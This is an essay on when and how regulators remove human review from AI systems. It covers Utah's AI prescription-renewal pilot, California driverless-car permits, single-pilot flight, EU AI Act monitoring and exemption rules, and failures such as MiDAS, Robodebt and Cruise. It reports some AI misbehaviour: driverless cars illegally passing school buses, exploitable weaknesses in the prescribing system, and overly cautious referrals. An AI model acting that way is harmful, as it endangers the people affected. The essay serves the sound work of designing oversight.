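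Doctronic's doctors withdraw in stages. They review the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them, then the next 1,000 after the system has sent them. From then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, which is aggregate review. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any stage. The original contract required only 250 reviews in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later applied the number to each group, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. This was a clear improvement, because otherwise the system could have been allowed to renew heart drugs on its own after doctors had reviewed only its renewals of allergy tablets.

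The office must approve the move to the second stage even after 250 reviews are complete, but the contract doesn't say what result would justify approval. It lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Utah has been stricter with newer pilots in which an AI recommends treatment. In the first stage of those pilots, two doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only if the doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and there are no missed safety stops.

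### What the Utah results measure

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* give the percentages, which work out roughly like this:

| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
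| – first doctor agreed | 66 |
| – first doctor wanted more information | 6 |
| – neither of two doctors found renewal appropriate | 2 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28 |
| – doctor considered this overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Doctronic prefers 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. The second doctor reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also give a second doctor some of the renewals the first had approved. The state reasonably defends the lower figure in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, where Utah officials reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

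A more serious limitation of both percentages is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information omitted a patient's failing kidneys, the doctor could approve the renewal and be counted as agreeing with the AI. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, and the presentation to the board lists improved requirements for such records among the pilot's enhancements.

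The early safety reports were reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the disagreements between AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which matters because the reviewing doctors work with the company.

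The pilot is also small. Nonalgorithmic cites data published by the public radio station KUER in October 2026, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached that number in nine months. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although the company expected to move to full automation soon. The published results therefore describe an AI with a human in the loop, and are little evidence of what happens once doctors stop reviewing renewals.

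### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians said that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight.

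Doctronic replies that ordinary renewals are often less careful than this. In its proposal to the state, it says that clinicians frequently renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking medicine they need. If that is right, the AI's eight-part questionnaire could be an improvement on a busy doctor's signature. The dispute depends on how many problems doctors catch at renewal and how many patients run out of medicine while waiting. The agreement rates don't measure either, but a trial could measure both by following patients who renewed through the AI and similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

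The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the demand for immediate suspension, arguing that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This was a fair response to that demand, but it did not address the board's main worry, which was about the stage when that review ends. The department also said that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and it has since set up a working group with the board.

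Responsibility for mistakes is also disputed. The office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, and Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind policy. Injured patients can still sue. Every prescription also carries a licensed doctor's name, which the office presents as proof of an accountable practitioner. But under the contract as signed, the licensing division will not take action against a doctor who relied on the AI and was involved only as the named prescriber. The patient knows whom to contact, but that doctor has much less at stake than one who examined the file.

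Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low-risk. Her commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. She worries more about expansion, and has warned that regulators who accept one narrow use may soon end up with much broader ones. Utah has already approved a second company to renew psychiatric drugs, and officials asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals. But the state has also narrowed the original pilot by removing butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug.

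### California's three permits for driverless cars

California has gone further by allowing cars to carry passengers without a driver. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit. A company first tests its cars with a trained safety driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over, which is human-on-the-loop oversight. It can then apply to test them with that seat empty, and finally to deploy them for public use. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

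To remove the safety driver, the company must certify that the car can drive itself under stated conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. It must keep a communication link between the car and remote staff, and give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with the vehicle. It needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. For deployment, it must also certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The DMV reviews the application, but these rules set no maximum crash rate.

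Revised regulations that the DMV proposed in April 2025 would require a company to complete at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage with ordinary cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, before applying for the next. The 50,000-mile minimum would screen out beginners, but it is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rules out only rates worse than one in about 17,000 miles. Someone driving 13,000 miles a year at that rate would have an injury crash roughly every 15 months.

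Remote staff take over part of the safety driver's role. They can advise the car when its software cannot determine how to proceed, but they do not watch the road continuously as the driver did. The car itself must be able to stop safely if something fails.

In August 2023, the utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars blocked fire engines and traffic, but they had no authority over the decision. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits two months later, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo continued to expand.

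### What the crash data can show

Waymo's record is the best evidence in any of these cases because it covers driving without a human driver. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares crashes from the company's driverless service up to January 2025 with crashes by human drivers on similar roads in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

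| Crashes | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All types, suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Even the smallest reduction in the first interval is more than a third. The researchers work for Waymo, but they took the crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check much of the work. The comparison depends more on the human benchmark. People do not report every minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report almost any contact, and the right correction for this difference is uncertain. This is less of a problem for serious crashes, which are harder to leave unreported.

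The study covered too few miles to show that the cars cause fewer deaths. The US road death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have about an even chance of covering the study's 56.7 million miles without a death. Ruling out a rate as high as the human one would take about 250 million miles with no deaths, and more if any occurred. The right benchmark is also uncertain, because the study covered ordinary streets and a large share of deaths happen on faster roads. A bigger fleet will cover the necessary miles, but its software and territory will change along the way, so the early miles may be weak evidence about the latest cars.

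The comparison also does not show what the safety driver contributed, because it compares driverless cars with cars that people drive, not with the same cars with someone ready to intervene. A safety driver might have prevented some of the remaining crashes or caused new ones by intervening at the wrong moment. This hardly matters to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi, but it is the main question for a regulator deciding when a new company may operate without safety drivers.

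The injury figures do not include harm caused by blocking fire engines. If someone dies in a burning building because a car delayed the fire engine by three minutes, no crash database will link the death to the car. San Francisco's objection was therefore consistent with everything in the table.

### One pilot at the controls

Airliners fly with at least two pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have promoted extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Airlines could then operate some long flights with two pilots instead of three or four. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study this idea and a more radical one, having a single pilot for the entire flight.

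The standard was much more demanding than in Utah or California. Supporters of the change had to show that one pilot at the controls would be as safe as today's two. The final report, published in 2025, concluded that they could not sufficiently show this with current cockpits.

Its reasons concern what a second pilot does that rarely shows up in statistics. Each pilot checks the other's actions and notices if the other becomes ill or falls asleep, and they divide the work in an emergency. A resting pilot is still on board, but needs time to reach the cockpit and may be groggy after waking. Using the toilet is also a problem for a pilot who is alone at the controls.

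An invented example shows how much a second pilot at the controls can matter. Suppose a pilot suddenly becomes incapacitated once in every million flying hours, and that the two pilots' illnesses are independent. With both at the controls, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in a trillion. With one resting, the aircraft has nobody in control once in every million hours, until the other pilot arrives. Aviation engineers usually design systems so that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours. To meet that standard, the aircraft would have to detect that its pilot was no longer responding and then fly itself safely for those few minutes, almost without fail.

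(The one in a trillion is too optimistic, because two pilots can eat the same bad meal. The gap would still be enormous.)

The report found that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot at the controls is safe enough. Under EASA's standard, that has the same result as proving it dangerous. Requiring proof of safety first seems right for airliners, where the existing arrangement is extremely safe and a single failure can kill hundreds of people. The same requirement might have delayed driverless cars, which appear to prevent serious injuries. EASA has turned to cockpit technology that could help two pilots before anyone relies on it to replace one.

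### Thresholds that rest on judgement

The two permits that have made progress, in Utah and California, each cover a narrow task under stated conditions, keep a person within reach and let officials withdraw permission. Both began with a period in which a human could correct the machine before it did harm. A federal waiver requires no such period. The single-pilot proposal also kept a person within reach, but a resting pilot may arrive too late.

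Driverless cars had a further advantage because people already count road crashes. Waymo could compare its crash rate with that of millions of human drivers and collect enough miles to find a difference. Utah has no similar count of the harm from ordinary renewals, and a second pilot's most useful interventions may leave no record because nothing went wrong. A regulator can remove the human in stages in any field, but the stages provide good evidence only where someone measures the outcome.

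None of the thresholds comes from an agreed level of risk. Utah's 250 renewals and California's proposed 50,000 miles are round numbers, and the federal waiver leaves the Chief AI Officer to decide and justify what counts as "unacceptable". In Utah, even 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. That rate may be tolerable for allergy tablets, but it is not for apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause severe bleeding. Utah's drug list puts apixaban in the same category as aspirin, so if the groups follow those categories, aspirin renewals could count towards releasing both drugs from human review.

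Basing the number of cases to check on a tolerated error rate would be more honest but might end the experiment. If Utah tolerated one serious error in 1,000 renewals, it would need 3,000 checked cases with no serious errors. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so reaching 3,000 would take almost four years even with all its drugs counted together, and the contract ran for 12 months. The state could pool results with other states, keep doctors reviewing renewals for the riskier drugs, or accept weaker evidence for the safer ones and state openly how much uncertainty it is accepting on patients' behalf.

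## How are exempted systems checked, monitored and returned to oversight?

A regulator that grants an exemption on weak evidence needs strong checks afterwards. Once caseworkers at the benefits agency stop reading individual files, nobody will notice wrong refusals during routine work, so someone has to look for them. The agency also needs a way to have caseworkers review individual files again.

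### Who checks the claim before release?

The cheapest check is a self-declaration, in which the provider tests its own system and declares that it meets the rules. Under *Article 43* of the EU's AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring, credit and benefits, assess their own compliance without an outside body, even if they claim no exemption. Only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and their providers can avoid one by fully applying official standards. The provider knows the system best, but it also loses sales if it finds a serious fault. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

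An independent reviewer has a different conflict of interest, because the provider usually chooses and pays the reviewer and can hire a more agreeable one next time. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested ways to reduce this conflict in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show which one mattered most, but a regulator could copy all of them for AI.

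A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The benefits agency might claim that its system, without caseworkers, will make at most one serious error per 1,000 decisions. It would then have to support several smaller claims:

- the system stayed within this limit in an independent test;
- today's applicants resemble those in the test;
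- the agency would notice a rise in errors within a month;
- it could stop the system and correct the decisions.

This gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. If today's applicants differ from those in the test, the argument fails even if every test result is accurate, and a reviewer using a checklist could easily miss that.

But the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of service. An agency whose software has run for years without a scandal could easily make the same assumption. The regulator should therefore pay a separate team to look for evidence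 against the safety case.

### Lighter checks for a similar model

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, evidence about one system can reduce the checks on another. Companies sign the code voluntarily to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models, which are separate from its human oversight rules. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions, one for models already proven comparably safe to another model and one for companies that cannot find independent evaluators after reasonable efforts.

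To use the first exception, the company compares its model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or follow the full rules.

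A "similarly safe or safer" model can also be exempt from the requirement to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code's text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, still requires monitoring after release and lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, for example after a certain period or when more people gain access.

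Reusing evidence is sensible for a slightly smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But the company compares the two models itself, so this exception partly replaces independent review with the company's own assessment. The exception for companies that can't find evaluators is harder to defend, because a shortage of evaluators doesn't make a model safer.

The same approach would suit the benefits agency less well. Another country's agency might use the same software, but its applicants, tax records and forms would differ. It could reuse tests of the software's general abilities but would still need its own test for serious errors.

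### What a monthly audit can find

After an exemption, aggregate review has to find the errors that caseworkers used to see. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a sample of 300 decisions, this gives:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in the sample |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 14% |
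| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% |

The agency might exempt an improved system with an error rate of 0.05% and reinvestigate 300 random decisions a month. If a bad update then raises the rate to 1%, the next full month's sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. By the end of that month, the system will have made about 80 serious errors in its 8,300 decisions.

One error doesn't prove that the error rate has risen, because the sample will contain one about every seven months even when the rate hasn't changed. After finding an error, the agency should check more files before it decides whether to stop the system.

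This simple alarm is useless for a system whose normal error rate is 0.5%, since most samples would set it off. The agency would need to check roughly 3,300 decisions to tell a 1% error rate from a 0.5% rate, and should raise the alarm at 24 errors, which gives about a 5% chance of being wrong either way. At 300 decisions a month, that would take 11 months. A less accurate system therefore needs a much larger audit, which reduces the savings from exempting it.

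The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 40%, like the caseworkers in the earlier example, the chance of finding an error at a true rate of 1% falls from 95% to 70%. The agency would need about 750 files to get back to 95%. Giving auditors enough time to phone applicants and check the original records would probably be better.

Small groups need separate samples here too, since only about six of the 300 decisions will concern applicants with foreign documents. Even if the system starts to get a fifth of their applications wrong, reviewers will find no errors in those six files about one month in four. Checking another 15 files from this group each month would reduce the chance of finding no errors to less than 1%.

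The agency can detect some faults without reinvestigating any cases. It decides about 400 applications each working day, and if it normally refuses 80 of them, a jump to 120 should raise an alarm the same day. But the daily total won't reveal a fault that refuses the wrong people but keeps the total at 80, so the agency still needs the random sample.

### Why complaints are not enough

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor way to detect a rise in errors. Suppose the agency refuses 20,000 applications a year, 300 of them wrongly, and receives 2,000 complaints from refused applicants. If a fifth of the wrongly refused families complain, they account for 60 of those complaints. Doubling the wrong refusals would then add only 60 complaints, or 3%, which is within the normal variation from year to year.

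People also have to know when an AI system has been used in a decision about them. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to tell people when those systems make or help make decisions about them. This notice will help people complain, but they won't learn from it whether the decision was wrong. The requirement also doesn't cover tools that have left the high-risk tier.

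### When the original evidence expires

A test result applies to one version of a system, used for one purpose on one kind of case. The AI Act partly reflects this by requiring a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a high-risk system is substantially modified. The Act's *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that could require one. A system that keeps learning can change without a new assessment if its provider specified those changes in advance.

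An exemption should have stricter limits, because no caseworker will be there to notice a bad update. Before changing versions, the agency could run the new version on 20,000 recent applications without acting on its decisions. Investigators would then need to check only the decisions where the two versions differ, perhaps 30 of them.

The evidence for an exemption can become out of date when new people use the system, even if the software stays the same. A prescription system that worked for people who renewed online might do worse in a nursing home, where patients take more medicines and staff answer the questions for them. The exemption should therefore list the groups and uses that the evidence covers, and the agency should restore human review for all other cases until it has tested the system on them.

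### Monitoring under the AI Act

*Article 72* sets out the AI Act's main monitoring duty. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, and check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Each provider must have a written monitoring plan. In a 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council dropped the planned mandatory template for this document and instead required the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

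Deployers must tell the provider about problems and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for benefit decisions, since a family may need longer to learn of an error, find a lawyer and request the records.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these deadlines:

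| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days |

The deadlines run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If nobody reviews individual decisions, an incident may go unnoticed, so even a two-day deadline depends on good monitoring. It is also unclear when a wrong refusal of benefits is serious enough to report. The Commission's guidance should settle such questions, but it missed its legal deadline of 2 August 2025, and only a draft was published that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

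After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

### Corrective action and wrongly claimed exemptions

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the AI Act's rules to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Article 79* requires an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to check whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and can restrict or ban the system if the operator fails to act. If a high-risk system complies but is still dangerous, *Article 82* lets the authority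 require measures to remove the risk.

A separate procedure, in the European Commission's *Article 80*, deals with providers that wrongly use the Article 6(3) self-assessment to leave the high-risk tier:

1. An authority finds sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk after all.
2. It evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
3. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply with the Act's requirements and take corrective action, and may set a deadline.
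4. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces fines, and the authority can restrict or withdraw the system.

A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements also faces a fine. But the procedure does not automatically stop the system while the provider corrects it, so applicants may keep receiving decisions made without the oversight that the authority has just found compulsory.

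The procedure also depends on somebody noticing that a provider has wrongly claimed the exemption. The duties to monitor performance and report incidents cover only high-risk systems, so that provider also stops sending the information that might reveal the mistake. The EU database is little help to authorities, because its entries for exempt systems no longer include the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption.

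The AI Act also seems to leave a gap for systems that are correctly exempt but harmful. If the form-reading tool that put wrong incomes in 2,000 files performs only a narrow procedural task, Article 80 doesn't apply because its provider classified it correctly. Article 82 doesn't apply because the tool isn't high-risk, and Article 79 allows corrective orders only if the tool breaks one of the few rules that still cover it. Data protection law or general product law might help, but the AI Act should let an authority restore oversight on evidence of harm alone.

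Other exemptions keep more of the monitoring. If the Commission limits Article 14 for a product because product law gives equivalent protection, Articles 72 and 73 remain in force. For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system.

These procedures have had little practical effect on high-risk systems so far, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, and neither do Articles 20 and 26. Articles 73 and 80 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* and *Article 80*.

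Some systems will answer to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, instead of a national authority. These include many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In four months, the benefits system would decide about 33,000 applications and, at an error rate of 1%, get about 330 of them seriously wrong.

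### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire if the two didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. If claimants didn't answer in time, the software could find them guilty of fraud by default. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the agency collected it from wages and tax refunds.

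Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem, some of them through a federal lawsuit in April 2015. The agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings by itself that August, 22 months after the launch. Its own review of the period, which it finished two years later, found:

| How the agency made the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | about 40,200 | 85% |
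| With some human involvement | about 22,600 | 44% |

The agency had wrongly accused people of fraud in about 44,000 cases. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022, after the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages, the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

A tiny audit would have been enough to catch this. If 85% of the automated findings were wrong from the start, the chance that five random ones were all correct was less than one in 10,000. The second row is a warning about returning to oversight, because staff involvement still left nearly half of the findings wrong. (The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference between them doesn't measure what the staff achieved.)

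### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it removed human checks much as an AI system might. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held only annual totals. The scheme divided each annual total evenly across the fortnights of the year and treated any difference from the reported income as a possible debt.

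A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lose the job and then correctly claim benefits for six months. Averaging made it look as if this person had earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while claiming. Staff had previously investigated such differences, often by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

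Government lawyers warned in 2014 that using averages in this way might be unlawful. The government still piloted the scheme in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. Newspapers soon reported complaints, and the national ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the scheme continued. From that year, members of an appeals tribunal also ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal these decisions, but each one corrected only one person's debt, and the department continued to use the method on everyone else.

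The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, more than three years after the expansion, and conceded a Federal Court test case that month. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. It agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. A class action brought A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

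Of these cases, Robodebt shows most clearly that monitoring alone can fail, because officials kept the scheme running despite warnings from lawyers, recipients and the tribunal. An outside body with the power to stop the scheme would have helped more than additional data.

### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met officials from California's DMV. The DMV later said that Cruise had not mentioned the dragging and had shown only the video up to the first stop. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video.

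The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October, 11 days after the crash. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software. It resumed testing in 2024 with people back behind the wheel. It also paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

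The suspension came quickly once the DMV had the evidence, and a staged permit should make such a return to safety drivers possible. The company's control of the recording was the weak point. A permit should require the company to send the complete data automatically after any injury, so that the regulator doesn't depend on what staff choose to show at a meeting.

A 2025 Waymo recall shows how outsiders can detect dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October, after a similar video from Atlanta. Waymo updated its software in November, but the Austin school district reported further violations. In December, Waymo formally recalled more than 3,000 cars, which in practice meant recording the software update as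 a safety fix. The district kept reporting violations after the recall, and federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026.

Nobody had reported an injury, so these events would not have appeared in Waymo's favourable injury statistics. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools during bus pick-up and drop-off times, but the company declined. The district had the best evidence but no power to suspend the service, even for a few hours a day.

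### Bringing people back

An exemption should specify in advance what will end it, because officials who have promoted a system will find reasons to wait. The benefits agency might agree to these triggers:

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Daily refusals rise by half | Hold all refusals until staff find the cause |
| One serious error in the monthly sample | Check another 1,000 decisions |
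| Three or more serious errors in those 1,000 | Return every refusal to a caseworker |
| New software version or new group of applicants | Keep human review until the system passes a test |
| No audit report for a month | Suspend the exemption |

The figures are illustrative, but the last row matters in any scheme because an agency under pressure can save money by skipping audits if the exemption continues without them. At the system's normal error rate of 0.05%, 1,000 decisions will contain three or more errors less than 2% of the time, so the third trigger will cause few false alarms.

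The power to suspend an exemption should belong to somebody who doesn't gain from it. The 2026 amendment's rules on binding commitments that companies make to the AI Office are a useful model. The AI Office can reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or its information was incomplete or misleading. A regulator could suspend an exemption on the same grounds, and the agency should have to produce new evidence before getting it back. After a suspension, the agency should also reopen the decisions it has made since the last satisfactory audit, without waiting for each family to appeal.

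The agency can return decisions to caseworkers only if it still employs them. If it has kept only two of its ten caseworkers, a suspension would leave roughly 6,700 applications a month undecided, and officials would be under great pressure to restart the faulty system. The agency could keep more caseworkers on appeals and audits and have them take over decisions if the exemption ends.

The agency's staff also need to stay in practice. A 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues covered doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Still, the agency would be prudent to have staff decide a random 5% of applications without seeing the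 system's answer. That is 5,000 files a year, which at ten minutes each would take about half of one caseworker's time. These decisions would also show how often staff make mistakes on their own.

Liability gives the provider and the agency a financial reason to notice problems early. EU countries must adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. The rules treat software as a product and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts can also presume a defect that is too difficult to prove. The rules cover injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, so a family that lost its income support would probably have to sue the agency under national law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

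*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, argues that the only way a provider can prove that its human backup works is to promise to pay if it fails. If customers can prove only half of the failures, the provider has to promise twice the loss to cover their losses on average. Courts in some countries won't enforce a promise that large, and insurers began excluding generative AI from some policies in January 2026. The argument comes from a theoretical model. A contract between the provider and the agency also wouldn't necessarily compensate applicants, so the law that permits an exemption should make the agency pay for wrongful refusals and let it recover the money from the provider.

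## Can AI agents be exempted action by action?

The benefits system makes one kind of decision, so a regulator can ask how often that decision goes wrong without a caseworker. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as email, file storage and payment services. It is harder to assess because it takes many kinds of action. Within a minute, an office agent might look up a phone number, answer a complaint and pay an invoice. Exempting all of these actions together would be reckless, but having a person check every step would remove most of the agent's benefit. An organisation could instead exempt some actions and keep human oversight for the others.

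### One agent, many purposes

The AI Act assigns systems to risk tiers by their intended purpose, but companies sell agents for their ability to do many different things. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's contracts, instructions and advertising present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and foreseeable. To keep high-risk uses out of the intended purpose, the provider must describe the system's limits clearly and concretely in all its materials.

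A system's risk tier is a poor guide to the risk of a particular action. An agent sold for "any office task" would probably be high-risk because it could rank job applicants, and the oversight duty would cover everything it does, including booking meeting rooms. If the provider credibly excluded hiring, credit and every other use listed in Annex III, Article 14 would not apply. The agent could then pay €100,000 invoices without falling under Article 14, because Annex III does not list supplier payments.

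The European Commission also applies its rule on combined systems to an agent's linked actions, so splitting the work into small steps does not take an agent out of the high-risk tier. Fetching one CV is trivial, but an agent that fetches 400 CVs, summarises them and emails a recruiter the ten best has helped decide who gets an interview.

The provider of a high-risk agent could still let it rename files without approval and require a person to approve each rejection letter, but this would be lighter oversight rather than an exemption.

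Testing is unlikely to justify an exemption for the whole agent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions and failures in advance. An error rate measured on 3,000 benefit applications is good evidence about similar applications, but if the agent gains access to the payroll system next week, it will face tasks that no earlier test covered.

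### Sorting the actions

An organisation can sort an agent's actions by four properties:

- reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo the action before it does damage;
- scale, meaning how many people or records it affects at once;
- value, meaning how much money or how important an interest is at stake;
- access, meaning which data and systems the agent can reach, and whether it can change them or only read them.

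Suppose the benefits agency's finance office uses an agent that takes 1,000 actions on an ordinary day:

| Action | Times a day | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the finance folder | 880 | No approval |
| Draft an email | 50 | No approval |
| Send an email | 50 | A person approves each one |
| Pay a known supplier up to €500 for a matching order | 18 | No approval, up to €5,000 a day in total |
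| Pay a new supplier | 2 | A person checks the bank details by phone and releases the payment |

Any action that isn't exempt needs approval. Drafting an email and sending it have different rules because a bad draft harms nobody until it is sent, and a sent email can't be reliably recalled.

The office now handles 52 approvals a day instead of 1,000. At 16 seconds each, 1,000 approvals would take about four and a half hours. The 52 take two hours, even at two minutes for each email and ten for each new supplier.

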